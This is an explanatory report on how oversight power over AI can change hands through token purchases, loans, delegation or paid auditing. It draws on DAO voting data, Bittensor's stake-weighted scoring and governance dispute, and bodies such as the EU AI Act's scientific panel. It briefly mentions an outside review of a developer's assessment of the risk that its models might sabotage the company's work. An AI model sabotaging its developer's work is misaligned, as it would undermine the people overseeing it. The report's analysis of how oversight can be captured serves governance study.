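# When oversight authority over AI can be bought, rented or delegated

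## What does it mean to buy, rent or delegate oversight of AI?

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking what AI systems do and stopping them where necessary. Regulators, company boards and outside testers all do some of this work. A law or contract usually fixes who holds the power, but some arrangements let it change hands. It can pass to whoever buys or borrows a voting token or collects other people's votes, and it can gradually shift to a company that pays its own auditor. Blockchain projects have held votes of this kind for years, mostly about money, and companies have paid their own auditors for much longer. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside AI and may or may not apply to it.

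### Flag, veto and audit

The mildest oversight power is the flag, the authority to raise a formal alarm. The European Union's AI Act gives this power to a scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel may send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at Union level, according to the Act's text in the European Commission's *Article 90*. The alert does not stop anything itself, and the Commission decides whether to use its powers to investigate. Each expert counts equally, because the implementing rules, in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, require a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60.

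OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company's business, holds a veto over model releases and can halt one even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists that authority among the commitments that the state's attorney general obtained. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice formally requested delays, as quoted by the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026).

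An audit is an inspection by outsiders who can see information the public cannot. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for audits of leading AI companies that combine rigorous third-party verification of safety and security claims with evaluation against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Current practice falls short of that, but partial examples exist. When Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage its work, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards.

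### Four ways to get hold of the power

The simplest way to get oversight authority over AI is to buy tokens or shares that carry votes. The buyer holds those votes for as long as they keep the tokens or shares.

Renting votes means getting to use them for a time, or for one decision, without lasting ownership. A person can do this by borrowing tokens, or by buying them with the intention of selling them afterwards. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of the lending protocol Aave who bought a large amount of its tokens solely for the duration of two votes. The rent can also be hard to see. *Votes as buy orders*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how an exchange could pay its customers interest on deposited tokens and recover the cost by voting with the deposits for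 its own benefit. Something close to part of this happened in 2022, when Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, registered to vote in Uniswap, a trading protocol, with tokens held in its wallets. It deregistered after a public outcry and said the registration had been a mistake.

A holder who delegates keeps the tokens but names a delegate to cast the votes until the holder takes them back. The delegate may be a person, a firm or a program.

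A company that pays its auditor gains influence over how the auditor uses its power, though the power formally stays with the auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and AI companies together fund most organisations that assess frontier AI. They see a significant risk that auditors competing for these contracts will resort to "rubber stamping", as they think financial auditors did before 2008. Even an assessor that takes no fee has a reason to soften its findings, because it needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model. Under proposals for regulatory markets, AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator.

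### One proposal, from submission to execution

A governance token is a tradable digital unit that gives its holder votes, usually one vote per token. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members vote with these tokens through software on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. The software can carry out the result without anyone's further consent, and its rules determine what a buyer of tokens gets.

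Suppose a DAO can veto updates to an AI model. It has 1,000,000 tokens, each worth $1, and holders of about 10% of them, or 100,000 tokens, usually vote. That turnout is slightly generous. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) found that recent votes in dozens of DAOs had an average turnout of 9.4% of the token supply and a median of 4.3%. A blockchain can move tokens by itself but cannot act inside a data centre, so suppose also that the developer's release system checks the DAO's software before it ships an update, holds the update during a vote, and refuses it if the software records a veto.

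The developer announces an update that one token holder thinks is unsafe. She argues her case on the DAO's forum, then submits a formal proposal consisting of a machine-readable instruction ("record a veto") and a description in ordinary language. Many DAOs accept proposals only from accounts with a minimum amount of voting power, which keeps out spam but also small holders.

The next steps follow the settings in OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, a guide to some widely used voting software. Nobody can vote for one day. The software then fixes every account's voting power for this decision, so tokens that change hands afterwards bring no votes. OpenZeppelin's *Governor*, which documents a similar system for another blockchain, explains that this snapshot defeats flash loans, in which someone borrows tokens, votes and repays within a single transaction. It does not defeat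 an ordinary loan, because a borrower who holds the tokens when the snapshot is taken can return them the next morning and still vote with their full weight all week. The one-day wait gives honest holders time to acquire or delegate tokens, but it gives a hostile buyer the same time.

Voting lasts a week. Only delegates can vote, so a holder who wants to cast her own votes must first name herself as her delegate, and undelegated tokens go unused. Suppose six delegates take part, with 30,000, 25,000, 15,000, 10,000, 10,000 and 10,000 votes. The two largest vote for the veto, the next three vote against, and the last abstains, which makes 55,000 votes for, 35,000 against and 10,000 abstaining.

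The software now applies two tests. The first is that votes for must exceed votes against, and they do. The second is that votes for plus abstentions must reach the quorum, the minimum that makes a decision count. OpenZeppelin notes that most DAOs using this software set the quorum at 4% of supply. Here that is 40,000 tokens, and votes for plus abstentions total 65,000. The veto passes with 5.5% of all tokens cast in favor.

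The proposal now waits in a queue under a timelock, a compulsory delay between passing and execution, which in this example lasts two days. In a DAO that manages money, this delay lets members inspect what they have approved, and sell their holdings and leave if they dislike it. Madhwal and colleagues add that a delay prevents nothing unless somebody notices the problem and has the authority to cancel. After the two days, an account triggers execution and the software records the veto, ten days after the submission. If the developer had not agreed to hold the update in the meantime, the model would have been in use for most of that time. A timelock protects a treasury by delaying changes, but here it delays a veto meant to stop a change. People whom the model might harm also have no equivalent of selling their holdings and leaving.

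### The right to vote and the right to profit

Pahari and colleagues explain that a company share normally combines a vote on the company's decisions with a claim on money, through dividends or resale. A governance token normally combines the same two rights. This combination is the main reason to expect token holders to vote with care, because a damaging decision makes their own tokens less valuable.

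Voting power is easily separated from economic interest. A delegate gets the vote while the holder keeps the gains and losses. In a loan, "the borrower has governance power without economic interest", as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, said in remarks quoted in FXStreet's *Vitalik thinks token-based decentralized governance is holding DeFi back* (2021). The lender has the economic interest without the votes. A buyer can also separate the two. *Votes as buy orders* describes an attacker who buys many tokens and at the same time takes an equal short position, a bet that their price will fall. The two positions cancel out, so the attacker loses nothing if the attacker's own votes wreck the token.

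Even a rule meant to keep the two rights together can separate them. Some DAOs require staking, which means holders must lock up their tokens before they can vote, so that they cannot vote and then immediately sell. In several of these DAOs, holders must lock their tokens for up to four years to get full voting power. Many find that too long, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them and issues a tradable substitute that pays out the profits minus a fee. According to Pahari and colleagues, only the intermediary receives the votes.

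### Measuring concentration

Researchers use several measures of how unevenly votes are distributed. The six delegates above, with 30, 25, 15, 10, 10 and 10% of the votes cast, can illustrate them.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares, which here is 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.205. The index is 1 when a single holder has everything and close to 0 when there are many equal holders. Dividing 1 by the index gives a more intuitive figure, the equivalent number of equal-sized holders, which is about 4.9 here.

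The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of voters who together hold more than half of the voting power. The largest delegate has 30%, which is too little, and the two largest have 55%, so the coefficient is 2. (The formula in Madhwal and colleagues stops at exactly half, though their text says more than half. The difference matters only when a group holds exactly 50%.)

The Gini coefficient, familiar from income statistics, measures inequality between holders. For shares s that add up to 1 among n holders, it is the sum of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all ordered pairs, divided by 2n. It is 0 when all hold the same amount and approaches 1 when one of many holds everything. The six delegates have a Gini coefficient of 0.25, which is fairly low even though two of them can decide everything. Adding 94 registered accounts with no votes raises it to about 0.96 but leaves the HHI and the Nakamoto coefficient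 unchanged. A DAO's Gini coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which accounts it includes.

All three also depend on which total the shares are measured against. The two largest delegates have 55% of the votes cast but only 5.5% of the tokens in existence.

### Why concentration is not yet capture

Capture is the use of an oversight power to benefit the overseen party or another private interest, against the power's purpose. The invented vote was concentrated, because two delegates decided it, but we can't tell from the numbers whether it was captured. The HHI would be 0.205 whether the two delegates were university laboratories that read the safety tests and disliked them or organizations taking money from a rival that wants the update delayed.

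In Madhwal and colleagues' data, the median DAO's largest delegate controls about 42% of delegated votes. They treat such figures as a measure of exposure to manipulation. To call a particular vote manipulated, they would want evidence about that vote, such as a documented side payment or a traceable loan of tokens used in it.

Capture can also happen where concentration is low. The developer could pay several hundred small holders to vote against a veto, or the developer's friends could run the forum and keep awkward proposals from reaching a vote, and every concentration index would still be low. The indices also count accounts rather than people, although one person may control several accounts and an exchange may hold thousands of people's tokens in a single account.

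OpenAI's committee and the EU's panel are both small by design, since few people can judge the evidence. Having few deciders is not a fault in itself, but it does make a vote easier to capture, because anyone trying to do so has to win over two delegates instead of two thousand.

### The case for letting oversight power move, and the case against

The best argument for delegation is expertise. Most people who hold a vote over an AI model will not read its safety evaluations, and delegation lets them pass the vote to someone who will. They can also take the vote back at any time, whereas most shareholders cannot remove a director so easily. Delegation also helps with participation, and low participation is dangerous. Pahari and colleagues cite Indexed Finance, a DAO where so few members were voting that an attacker nearly took money from its treasury before a prominent member raised the alarm.

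Incentives also differ, since a voter with locked tokens loses money on a bad decision and an appointed official often does not. None of the staking DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined had suffered an attack by someone who bought up votes. According to *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025), token voting could also fix old defects of shareholder proxy voting, including uncounted votes and confusion over who owns lent shares. As for paid auditors, Brundage and colleagues favour a private auditing profession partly because governments may lack the technical expertise and agility to do the work alone.

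However, a market gives votes to those who will pay most for them, and in AI oversight the developer and its competitors have the most to gain. *A Review of DAO Governance* finds that token voting leaves the conflict between large and small holders in place. Delegation brings in expertise, but in the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, it often also concentrated votes in fewer hands. In *Moving beyond coin voting governance*, Buterin calls decentralised governance in some contexts "both necessary and dangerous" and wants to replace token voting in its present form. In 2026, The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* reported that Buterin still considered the usual design inefficient and open to capture.

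I think how far the favourable arguments apply to AI depends on whose losses the token price reflects. When a DAO votes on its own treasury, a bad decision lowers the value of the voters' own tokens, so the incentive argument is strong. But much of the harm from a bad decision about an AI model may fall on people who hold no tokens. The token price might even rise when a risky update is released early, and locking up tokens would then tie voters more firmly to an interest that differs from the public's.

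## Where do tokens or stake already decide how AI is judged?

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people to produce AI output, is the main working example. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Participants score one another's AI systems, and each score counts in proportion to the amount of TAO, the network's token, staked with the participant who gave it.

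### How Bittensor turns stake into scores

The network consists of subnets, separate markets for particular kinds of AI work such as language modelling, image generation or protein folding. Maymin, who co-owns a project on the network, counted 128 subnets in March 2026, each with at most 256 participants (*Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, 2026). Miners run the AI systems that do the work, and validators test the miners and score their output. The network pays both in newly created tokens, worth about $1.2 million a day at that month's prices.

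A validator gains weight by staking tokens. Holders who don't want to score anything can delegate their tokens to a validator by staking with it, which adds to the validator's weight and earns them a share of its income.

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes how the network combines scores using a procedure called Yuma consensus. Every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes, the software collects all the validators' scores in a subnet. For each miner, it finds the stake-weighted median, the score with half the stake on either side. It cuts outlying scores back to that median, adds up the adjusted scores weighted by stake, and pays the miners accordingly.

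Suppose three validators hold 40, 35 and 25% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. The stake-weighted median is 0.6, so the software lowers the 0.7 to 0.6, and the miner's combined score is 0.04 + 0.21 + 0.15 = 0.40. If the validators give the same scores but hold 55, 30 and 15% of the stake, the median drops to 0.1, because the first validator alone holds more than half. The software then lowers the other two scores to 0.1, so they no longer raise the result, and the miner's combined score is 0.1.

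Validators earn more the closer their scores stay to the median over time. This makes corrupt or random scoring expensive for a minority, and Lui and Sun say the design resists collusion by up to half of the validators' stake. But a validator who notices something the majority has missed also loses money by scoring honestly. That would be a serious defect in safety oversight, since a warning is most useful when few others have given it.

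The standard split of each subnet's new tokens is 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner, usually the person who created it and set its task. Since October 2026 owners have been able to change the split once a week, according to Bittensor's *Releases*. They can take up to 33% themselves and give validators up to 50%, but must leave miners at least 33%.

Stake also decided how much each subnet received until February 2025, because the 64 largest validators divided the new tokens among the subnets. A market then replaced this system. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that since July 2026 a subnet's share has depended mainly on the average price of its own token. People who buy that token therefore help decide which kinds of AI work get paid.

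None of this is safety oversight, because validators check how well a miner did the subnet's task. A miner that accurately answers a request for dangerous instructions could score highly if the task rewards accuracy. A low score reduces the miner's pay, but it doesn't alert anyone or stop the model from running elsewhere. The closest thing to a veto is the power to cut off a whole subnet's rewards. TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* describes this as a tool that validators or the network's three keyholders can use against a subnet that fakes its work. In principle, someone could create a subnet whose task was to find safety failures in AI models, and the people who held stake would then decide whose findings counted.

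### How much of the stake the largest wallets hold

Lui and Sun collected daily snapshots of every wallet in all 64 subnets active at the time, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. That gave them about 6.7 million records on 121,567 wallets. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. The figure ranged from 38% to almost 100% and was below half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a 51% majority of the stake.

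The 90% figure overstates how few people control the scores, because it includes miners, whose stake gives them no say in scoring. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66% of the stake. The top 1% can also be a larger group than it sounds. Lui and Sun describe some subnets with 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, where 1% is 100 to 200 wallets. A subnet has at most 256 participants at a time, so they appear to have counted everyone who ever took part.

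The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is easier to interpret here, had a median of 0.06 among validators, equivalent to about 17 validators of equal size. That is concentrated, but far from control by a single validator. In the most concentrated subnet the index reached 0.47, or about two equal validators. Subnets with more wallets were less concentrated (correlation −0.67), as were older ones (−0.59), though the decrease with age levelled off after about six months.

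Lui and Sun also asked whether the network pays for quality. Among miners, the correlation between stake and reward was between 0.5 and 0.8 in most subnets, while the correlation between reward and "trust", the network's own performance measure, was only 0.1 to 0.3. They conclude that rewards track stake much more closely than performance. Both work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. The finding about stake is solid, but the one about performance is weaker because trust measures how far validators agree about a miner. Nobody compared the miners' output with an outside standard, so we can't tell from the data whether the best AI systems earned the most.

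These figures describe an older version of the network. The data stop the day before the February 2025 upgrade that introduced the market for subnet tokens, and Lui and Sun expected the upgrade to change the distribution of power. Later figures are much less detailed. According to Bittensor's release list, nearly half of all TAO in July 2026 sat on the root network, a top layer where validators collect stake that counts across subnets. Bittensor's *Root Reborn* puts the amount delegated to these validators at about 5.4 million TAO. Neither figure shows how unevenly that stake is divided among them.

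### Who can change the rules

Holding stake gives a validator power over scores, but the power to rewrite the scoring software is separate. In the original design, described in Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), a "triumvirate" of three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network, proposed changes. Each proposal then needed approval from more than half the members of a senate of high-stake validators.

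Anyone with enough tokens could join Bittensor's senate. A member needed more than 2% of all stake, their own or other people's, according to Bittensor's earlier documentation. When all twelve seats were full, a newcomer could replace the member with the least stake by having more, according to the data site Taostats. The senate could block upgrades but not propose them.

According to Bittensor's *Governance*, as of mid-2026 the developers have removed that senate from the software and there is no on-chain voting. Three foundation keys control "sudo", the privileged access through which every upgrade and rule change passes. For example, according to RaoFoundation's August 2026 release notice, *Runtime 452 (proposed)*, an automated system had already signed the upgrade, which would take effect as soon as the triumvirate signed too.

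Some outside accounts are more flattering. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) reported that Steeves became an ordinary participant in February 2026, that the chief executive post disappeared, and that no central entity could override the network's decisions any longer. The last claim contradicts Bittensor's own documentation.

Covenant AI, one of the network's most prominent developers, had already announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving over this question. It had used Bittensor to train Covenant-72B, a language model, on computers lent by more than 70 independent contributors. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, used that phrase to describe the network's governance. Dare said that Steeves still controlled the triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of stopping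 the token rewards to Covenant's subnets, taking away its moderators' powers in its own community channels, and timing large sales of TAO to put pressure on the company. The token's price fell 15% in two hours.

The same day, a new website called Tao Papers published material from several whistleblowers. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, the site claimed that 38 of the network's 41 upgrades since 2023 came from infrastructure under Steeves's control. The other two signers allegedly approved them within minutes and without public discussion.

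The Block and Unchained both reported that Steeves did not answer the charges in his first public replies. He wrote that the episode would lead to "headless" subnets that run without a controlling team, and to a new system in which ownership of a subnet depends on locked tokens.

The case against Steeves personally rests on an angry former partner and a whistleblower site. Dare also had a financial interest, and sold about 37,000 TAO, worth some $10.2 million, as he left, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Conviction Test* (2026). It is normal in software for a lead developer to prepare most upgrades. The allegation that the other signers approved those upgrades within minutes matters more, because their job was to act as a check.

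The gap between formal and actual control is clear even without Dare's account. By Bittensor's own description, a validator with 60% of a subnet's stake can determine the subnet's scores but has no vote on an upgrade that changes how the software counts stake. Three keyholders could redefine the voting weight that people bought TAO to get, and the senate's removal took away the only formal vote those buyers had on such changes.

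Ownership of a subnet has become easier to buy since the dispute. The July 2026 upgrade lets challengers contest the ownership of any subnet more than a year old. They lock up the subnet's tokens to build "conviction", a score that grows towards the amount locked, reaching about 63% of it after 43 days and 86% after 86 days, according to Arbos. Since August, a single account has needed a conviction of 18% to take over, according to the release list. A challenger would have to lock about 28% of the eligible tokens to reach that in 43 days, or about 21% to reach it in 86. The challenger must also beat the existing owner, whose own locked tokens count in full immediately. The winner gets the owner's share of the rewards and can change the split.

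Steeves also promised a new voting system by the summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. The system was not yet running in August 2026, when Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) was last revised, and the release list shows no launch through October. Under the plan, up to 20 hand-picked people may submit proposals, and two of the three triumvirate members must approve a proposal within seven days. Up to 32 reviewers then have between 24 hours and two days to object. Half of their seats go to the accounts with the most stake and half to the owners of the subnets with the highest-priced tokens. An account's stake is measured over about 30 days before it can qualify for a stake seat, so nobody can get one by borrowing stake overnight.

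The plan would restore a check, but a weaker one than the senate, which used to have to approve every upgrade. Under the plan, an upgrade would take effect unless at least 51% voted against it within two days. Appointing and removing triumvirate members would go through the same process, so the triumvirate would have to approve any change to its own membership.

### Community votes on how AI should behave

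Bittensor's disputes are about money and software. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a community governs alignment, meaning the values a model follows and the harms it avoids. They conclude that people have explored the idea but not put it into practice. They found that even the blockchain AI companies Modulus Labs and Giza were considering DAO structures only for technical settings, not for the models themselves.

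In one project involving Anthropic, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a language model, and the resulting model showed less social bias than one that followed the standard principles. OpenAI funded similar trials. The organisers found that public opinion shifted often, the selection of participants was biased, and no method of combining views worked well on polarising questions.

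In their survey, Allen and colleagues give two main reasons why none of this lasted. It is hard to combine the values of very different groups, and AI companies have a centralised structure and little incentive to give up control. Even companies with unusual, socially minded charters have come under pressure from the large investors and suppliers who provide their computing power. Allen and colleagues are cautious about these explanations and say the exact barriers are difficult to identify.

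They also think a community vote suits only some decisions, and not low-level choices about a model's architecture. The values a model should follow are a better candidate, because the question is what people want. Safety thresholds for releasing a model fall in between, since setting them involves a value judgement but also requires technical knowledge that most voters lack. Unfortunately, a veto would matter most for these thresholds.

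Inclusive.AI is one of the few experiments to use a DAO's voting tools for this purpose. For *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues recruited 114 American users of generative AI and showed them GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. The participants discussed it with a chatbot and then with one another, after which they had 48 hours to vote on how the model should change.

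The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four arrangements. Half used weighted voting, the usual one vote per token. The others used quadratic voting, where the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent, so four tokens give two votes. Within each half, everyone in some groups received the same number of tokens, while in other groups 20% of the people received 80% of the tokens. The table shows the average share of their tokens that participants put on each option. The published averages do not add up to exactly 100%.

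| Arrangement | Keep the model | More specific facts | User feedback loop | Analyse emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

"More specific facts" came first in every case. Sharma and colleagues note that the gap between the feedback loop and the analysis of emotions narrowed when a few people held most of the tokens. They warn that influential minorities could pull AI design away from what most users want.

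The warning is reasonable, but these numbers barely support it. They are averages of how each person divided their own tokens, with large and small holders counted equally, so they don't measure how far the large holders swung the result. The groups were also small, at 27 to 30 people each, and opinions within them varied widely. Even the largest difference between equal and unequal groups, the drop from 43% to 33% under quadratic voting, could easily be chance.

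The evidence on how people felt about the voting is stronger. Participants worried less about unexpected outcomes if they had quadratic votes or were in groups with equal tokens, and both effects were statistically significant. Equal tokens also made people see the process as more politically equal. Yet average satisfaction varied little, from 3.9 to 4.2 out of 5, and was highest in the group that combined quadratic voting with unequal tokens. People can apparently be content with a process in which a few hold most of the power. Some participants doubted that any developer would implement the result, and the experiment did not require any developer to do so.

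### Using stake to enforce decisions about AI

Voting software can't control what happens on an AI company's servers, so several proposals rely on financial penalties instead. Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could put up a stake and lose part of it (known as slashing) if they fail to prove that they trained a model as the community decided. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for a leading model, because the methods for verifying training aren't nearly advanced enough.

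It is easier to check that an operator ran the model it promised. In one family of designs that Allen and colleagues describe, the operator deposits collateral and publishes only the result. For a limited time, anyone else with a deposit can claim that a different result is correct. Each side has committed itself to a record of every step in its computation. The blockchain software compares the two records at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on until a single disputed step remains, which takes about 40 comparisons for a dispute over a trillion steps. The software then carries out that step itself and takes the loser's deposit.

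Two blockchain services, Arbitrum and Optimism, already use this method for ordinary computations. Applying it to AI models is harder, partly because the same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, which makes an honest operator look dishonest. Researchers have built several systems to address this problem. But even a perfect system would show only that the operator ran the right model, so a dangerous model would pass as long as the operator ran it as promised.

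*Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025) proposes giving each AI agent an AgentBound Token, a permanent digital identity that the agent cannot sell and that records its performance and compliance with ethical standards. The agent would have to stake this token to do risky work. For example, a trading agent might stake a token that certifies its compliance with market rules in order to receive live data from a stock exchange. If it manipulated the market, it would automatically lose part of the stake, and repeated offences would get it temporarily blacklisted.

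Chaffer is aware that stake tends to concentrate power, and adds several limits. An agent's influence would depend on its record as well as its stake, and would shrink if the agent stopped contributing. No agent could stake more than a fixed amount for governance. "Validator DAOs" made up of humans and highly rated AI agents would audit the scores and settle disputes, and a panel of humans could review a contested penalty.

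Chaffer calls the framework "purely theoretical", and it has some large gaps. Validators would have to judge whether a trade was manipulative, because software can't settle that by repeating a single step, as it can with a disputed computation. The validators would hold stakes of their own, and the humans on the review panel would win their places by staking reputation tokens, which leaves open the question of who controls the judges. A cap on each agent also does little if one company runs a thousand agents, unless the validators can tell that the agents belong to the same company.

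The penalty may also be too small. An agent's operator who stands to make $1 million from manipulation will not be deterred by losing a $10,000 stake, and a stake large enough to deter them would exclude smaller operators. Chaffer also allows a form of renting. For example, a logistics AI with a safety certificate could lease its token to a delivery fleet for a fee, while remaining liable for what the fleet does. The fleet would then operate under a safety record that another system had earned.

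## How concentrated does token voting become?

In most organisations that vote by token, a handful of accounts hold nearly all the votes that can be cast. The newest evidence is a November 2026 study by Madhwal and colleagues, who began with all 7,864 organisations on Tally, a website for following and casting DAO votes. More than half had never recorded a proposal, and many others were tests or ran only on practice networks. The researchers excluded most of the rest because they lacked matching price data, which the study needed to examine token returns. That left 54 DAOs, and for 52 of them the researchers could see how many votes each delegate held on 5 October 2026.

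The median share of delegated votes was 42% for the largest delegate, 89% for the five largest together and 98% for the ten largest. The median Nakamoto coefficient was 2, so in a typical DAO two delegates who agree can outvote everyone else. The largest delegate's share ranged from under 5% to 100% across DAOs. The median HHI was 0.25, equivalent to about four delegates of equal size. Bittensor's validators are less concentrated by this measure, with the equivalent of 17 validators of equal size in the median subnet.

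A quorum often fails to stop a few voters from deciding for everyone. In 24 of the 38 DAOs for which Madhwal and colleagues had usable figures, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. The proportion was nearly the same (14 of 23) among DAOs that had completed a vote in the previous year, so abandoned projects don't explain it. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum exceeded all delegated votes combined, so nothing could pass until holders delegated more tokens.

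Delegates who meet a quorum can still lose, since other delegates can vote against them. Madhwal and colleagues also warn that none of these figures shows that large delegates coordinate or that anyone has captured a vote. The sample leaves out DAOs that vote only off the blockchain, and it is less likely to include projects that failed or lost their market listing.

Voting power does not seem to spread out as DAOs grow. DAOs with more valuable tokens had more holders and delegates, but Madhwal and colleagues found no reliable sign that these DAOs divided votes more evenly. They compared only 28 DAOs, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

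### Has concentration changed over time?

Earlier studies found much the same pattern. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) examined three prominent DAOs: Compound, a lending protocol; Uniswap; and ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum accounts. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to 21 DAOs. In 17 of them, fewer than ten delegates held a majority, and the median Nakamoto coefficient was 3. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) has later figures for the original three. The table shows how many delegates it took to reach a majority of delegated votes.

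| DAO | March 2022 | January 2023 | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Uniswap | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| ENS | 18 | 19 | 1 |

Compound and Uniswap became somewhat less concentrated. ENS, once the most dispersed of the three, ended up with a single delegate holding more than half the delegated votes. Pahari and colleagues found that ENS had allowed tokens from its own treasury to register for voting. The DAO may therefore have set up this delegate itself, rather than an outsider having bought control, though neither study confirms this.

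### Why so few tokens carry votes

Pahari and colleagues' April 2026 study is more useful for understanding causes. They chose 48 Ethereum DAOs with the largest treasuries, all open to anyone and with a recent vote, and read the software that governs each one. They counted where the tokens were on 1 September 2025.

Concentration begins with the first distribution. Uniswap, for example, divided its tokens among its team, early investors and early users, as Fritsch and colleagues describe. Anyone could buy tokens after that, but the early recipients already had a large advantage. In 39 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, the top ten holders have more than half of the voting power.

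A large part of the supply is not in ordinary circulation. In 28 of the DAOs, the treasury holds at least 10% of the tokens. In 27, some tokens are still "unvested", meaning the recipients, usually people who work on the project, have yet to earn full ownership. Companies don't allow unvested shares to be voted. DAOs find this harder to prevent because their software treats all tokens the same, and Pahari and colleagues found five DAOs in which unvested tokens were registered to vote. New tokens are also a risk to small holders. Nineteen of the DAOs put no limit on creating them, so a vote could dilute everyone's share.

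Most of the remaining tokens have no votes either, because their holders never registered. In 36 of the 48 DAOs, an account must register before it can vote, often by naming itself as its delegate. On average, only 21% of outstanding tokens (those outside the treasury and fully vested) are registered in these DAOs. The share exceeds half in only four, two of which register holders automatically. Identity checks may reduce registration further. The lending project Goldfinch requires one, and only about 0.4% of its tokens are registered.

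Uniswap has issued one billion tokens, of which about 371 million are in the treasury and 629 million are outstanding. Only about 192 million are registered to vote, so 96 million tokens, under 10% of the total, make a majority of the possible votes. In ENS, about 4 million of 100 million tokens are registered, so a majority takes about 2% of the total.

Low registration concentrates power because large holders take part more than small ones. Feichtinger and colleagues found this pattern across accounts, and they point out that the blockchain fee for casting a vote matters less to someone with millions of tokens than to someone with ten. Fritsch and colleagues cite a participation rate of about 70% of shares in American companies, compared with less than 10% of all tokens in an average Compound or Uniswap vote.

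Third parties hold many of the unregistered tokens. Pahari and colleagues found that centralised exchanges, companies that trade and store cryptocurrency for customers, hold more than 10% of outstanding tokens on average. Automated trading and lending services hold another 3.5%, and many of these services have no function for registering to vote. In 14 of the 36 DAOs that require registration, these exchanges and services hold more tokens than are registered. The tokens' owners gave up the vote in return for convenience or interest payments.

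Those votes usually go unused, but an exchange can also gain them, as Binance did when it registered tokens in Uniswap in 2022. Blockworks' *Binance Unintentionally Delegated 13.2 Million UNI Tokens* reported that the exchange then had 5.9% of the DAO's voting power, second only to the 6.7% held by a16z, a venture capital firm. The 13.2 million tokens were only 1.3% of Uniswap's supply, but Binance's share of the votes was more than four times as large because so few other holders had registered.

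Binance's claim that this was a mistake is plausible. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said the company had only moved tokens between its own wallets and does not vote with customers' tokens, according to The Block's *Binance didn't intend to delegate 13 million UNI tokens, says CEO* (2022). Uniswap's founder, Hayden Adams, gave an explanation that fits this account. The receiving wallet had delegated a smaller amount earlier, and Uniswap's software automatically adds any tokens that arrive later to the delegation. An exchange can therefore unintentionally become a leading voter through tokens it holds for customers, without buying any or asking those customers.

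Lido, a DAO in the same study, has no registration step. Binance is the largest holder of its tokens, and Pahari and colleagues think the stake is big enough to guarantee the outcome of a vote, though they report no case of Binance using it that way. It is also legally unclear whether the votes belong to the exchange's customers. Shares kept at a broker remain the customer's property, but in the bankruptcies of the cryptocurrency companies Celsius and FTX, customers ranked as unsecured creditors, as if they had lent the companies their tokens.

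### How long lock-ups send votes to intermediaries

In four of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, requiring voters to lock up their tokens led to some of the heaviest concentration of voting power.

Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange run by software, is the clearest case. Holders choose how long to lock their tokens, up to four years, and a longer lock brings more votes. The votes shrink as the end date approaches. If they fall in proportion to the time left, a holder who locks 1,000 tokens for four years starts with 1,000 votes, has 750 after one year and 500 after two, and can restore the full number only by extending the lock to four years again.

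Curve also shares its profits in proportion to votes, so even a holder with no interest in governance must lock tokens for the maximum period, and keep renewing the lock, to earn the most income.

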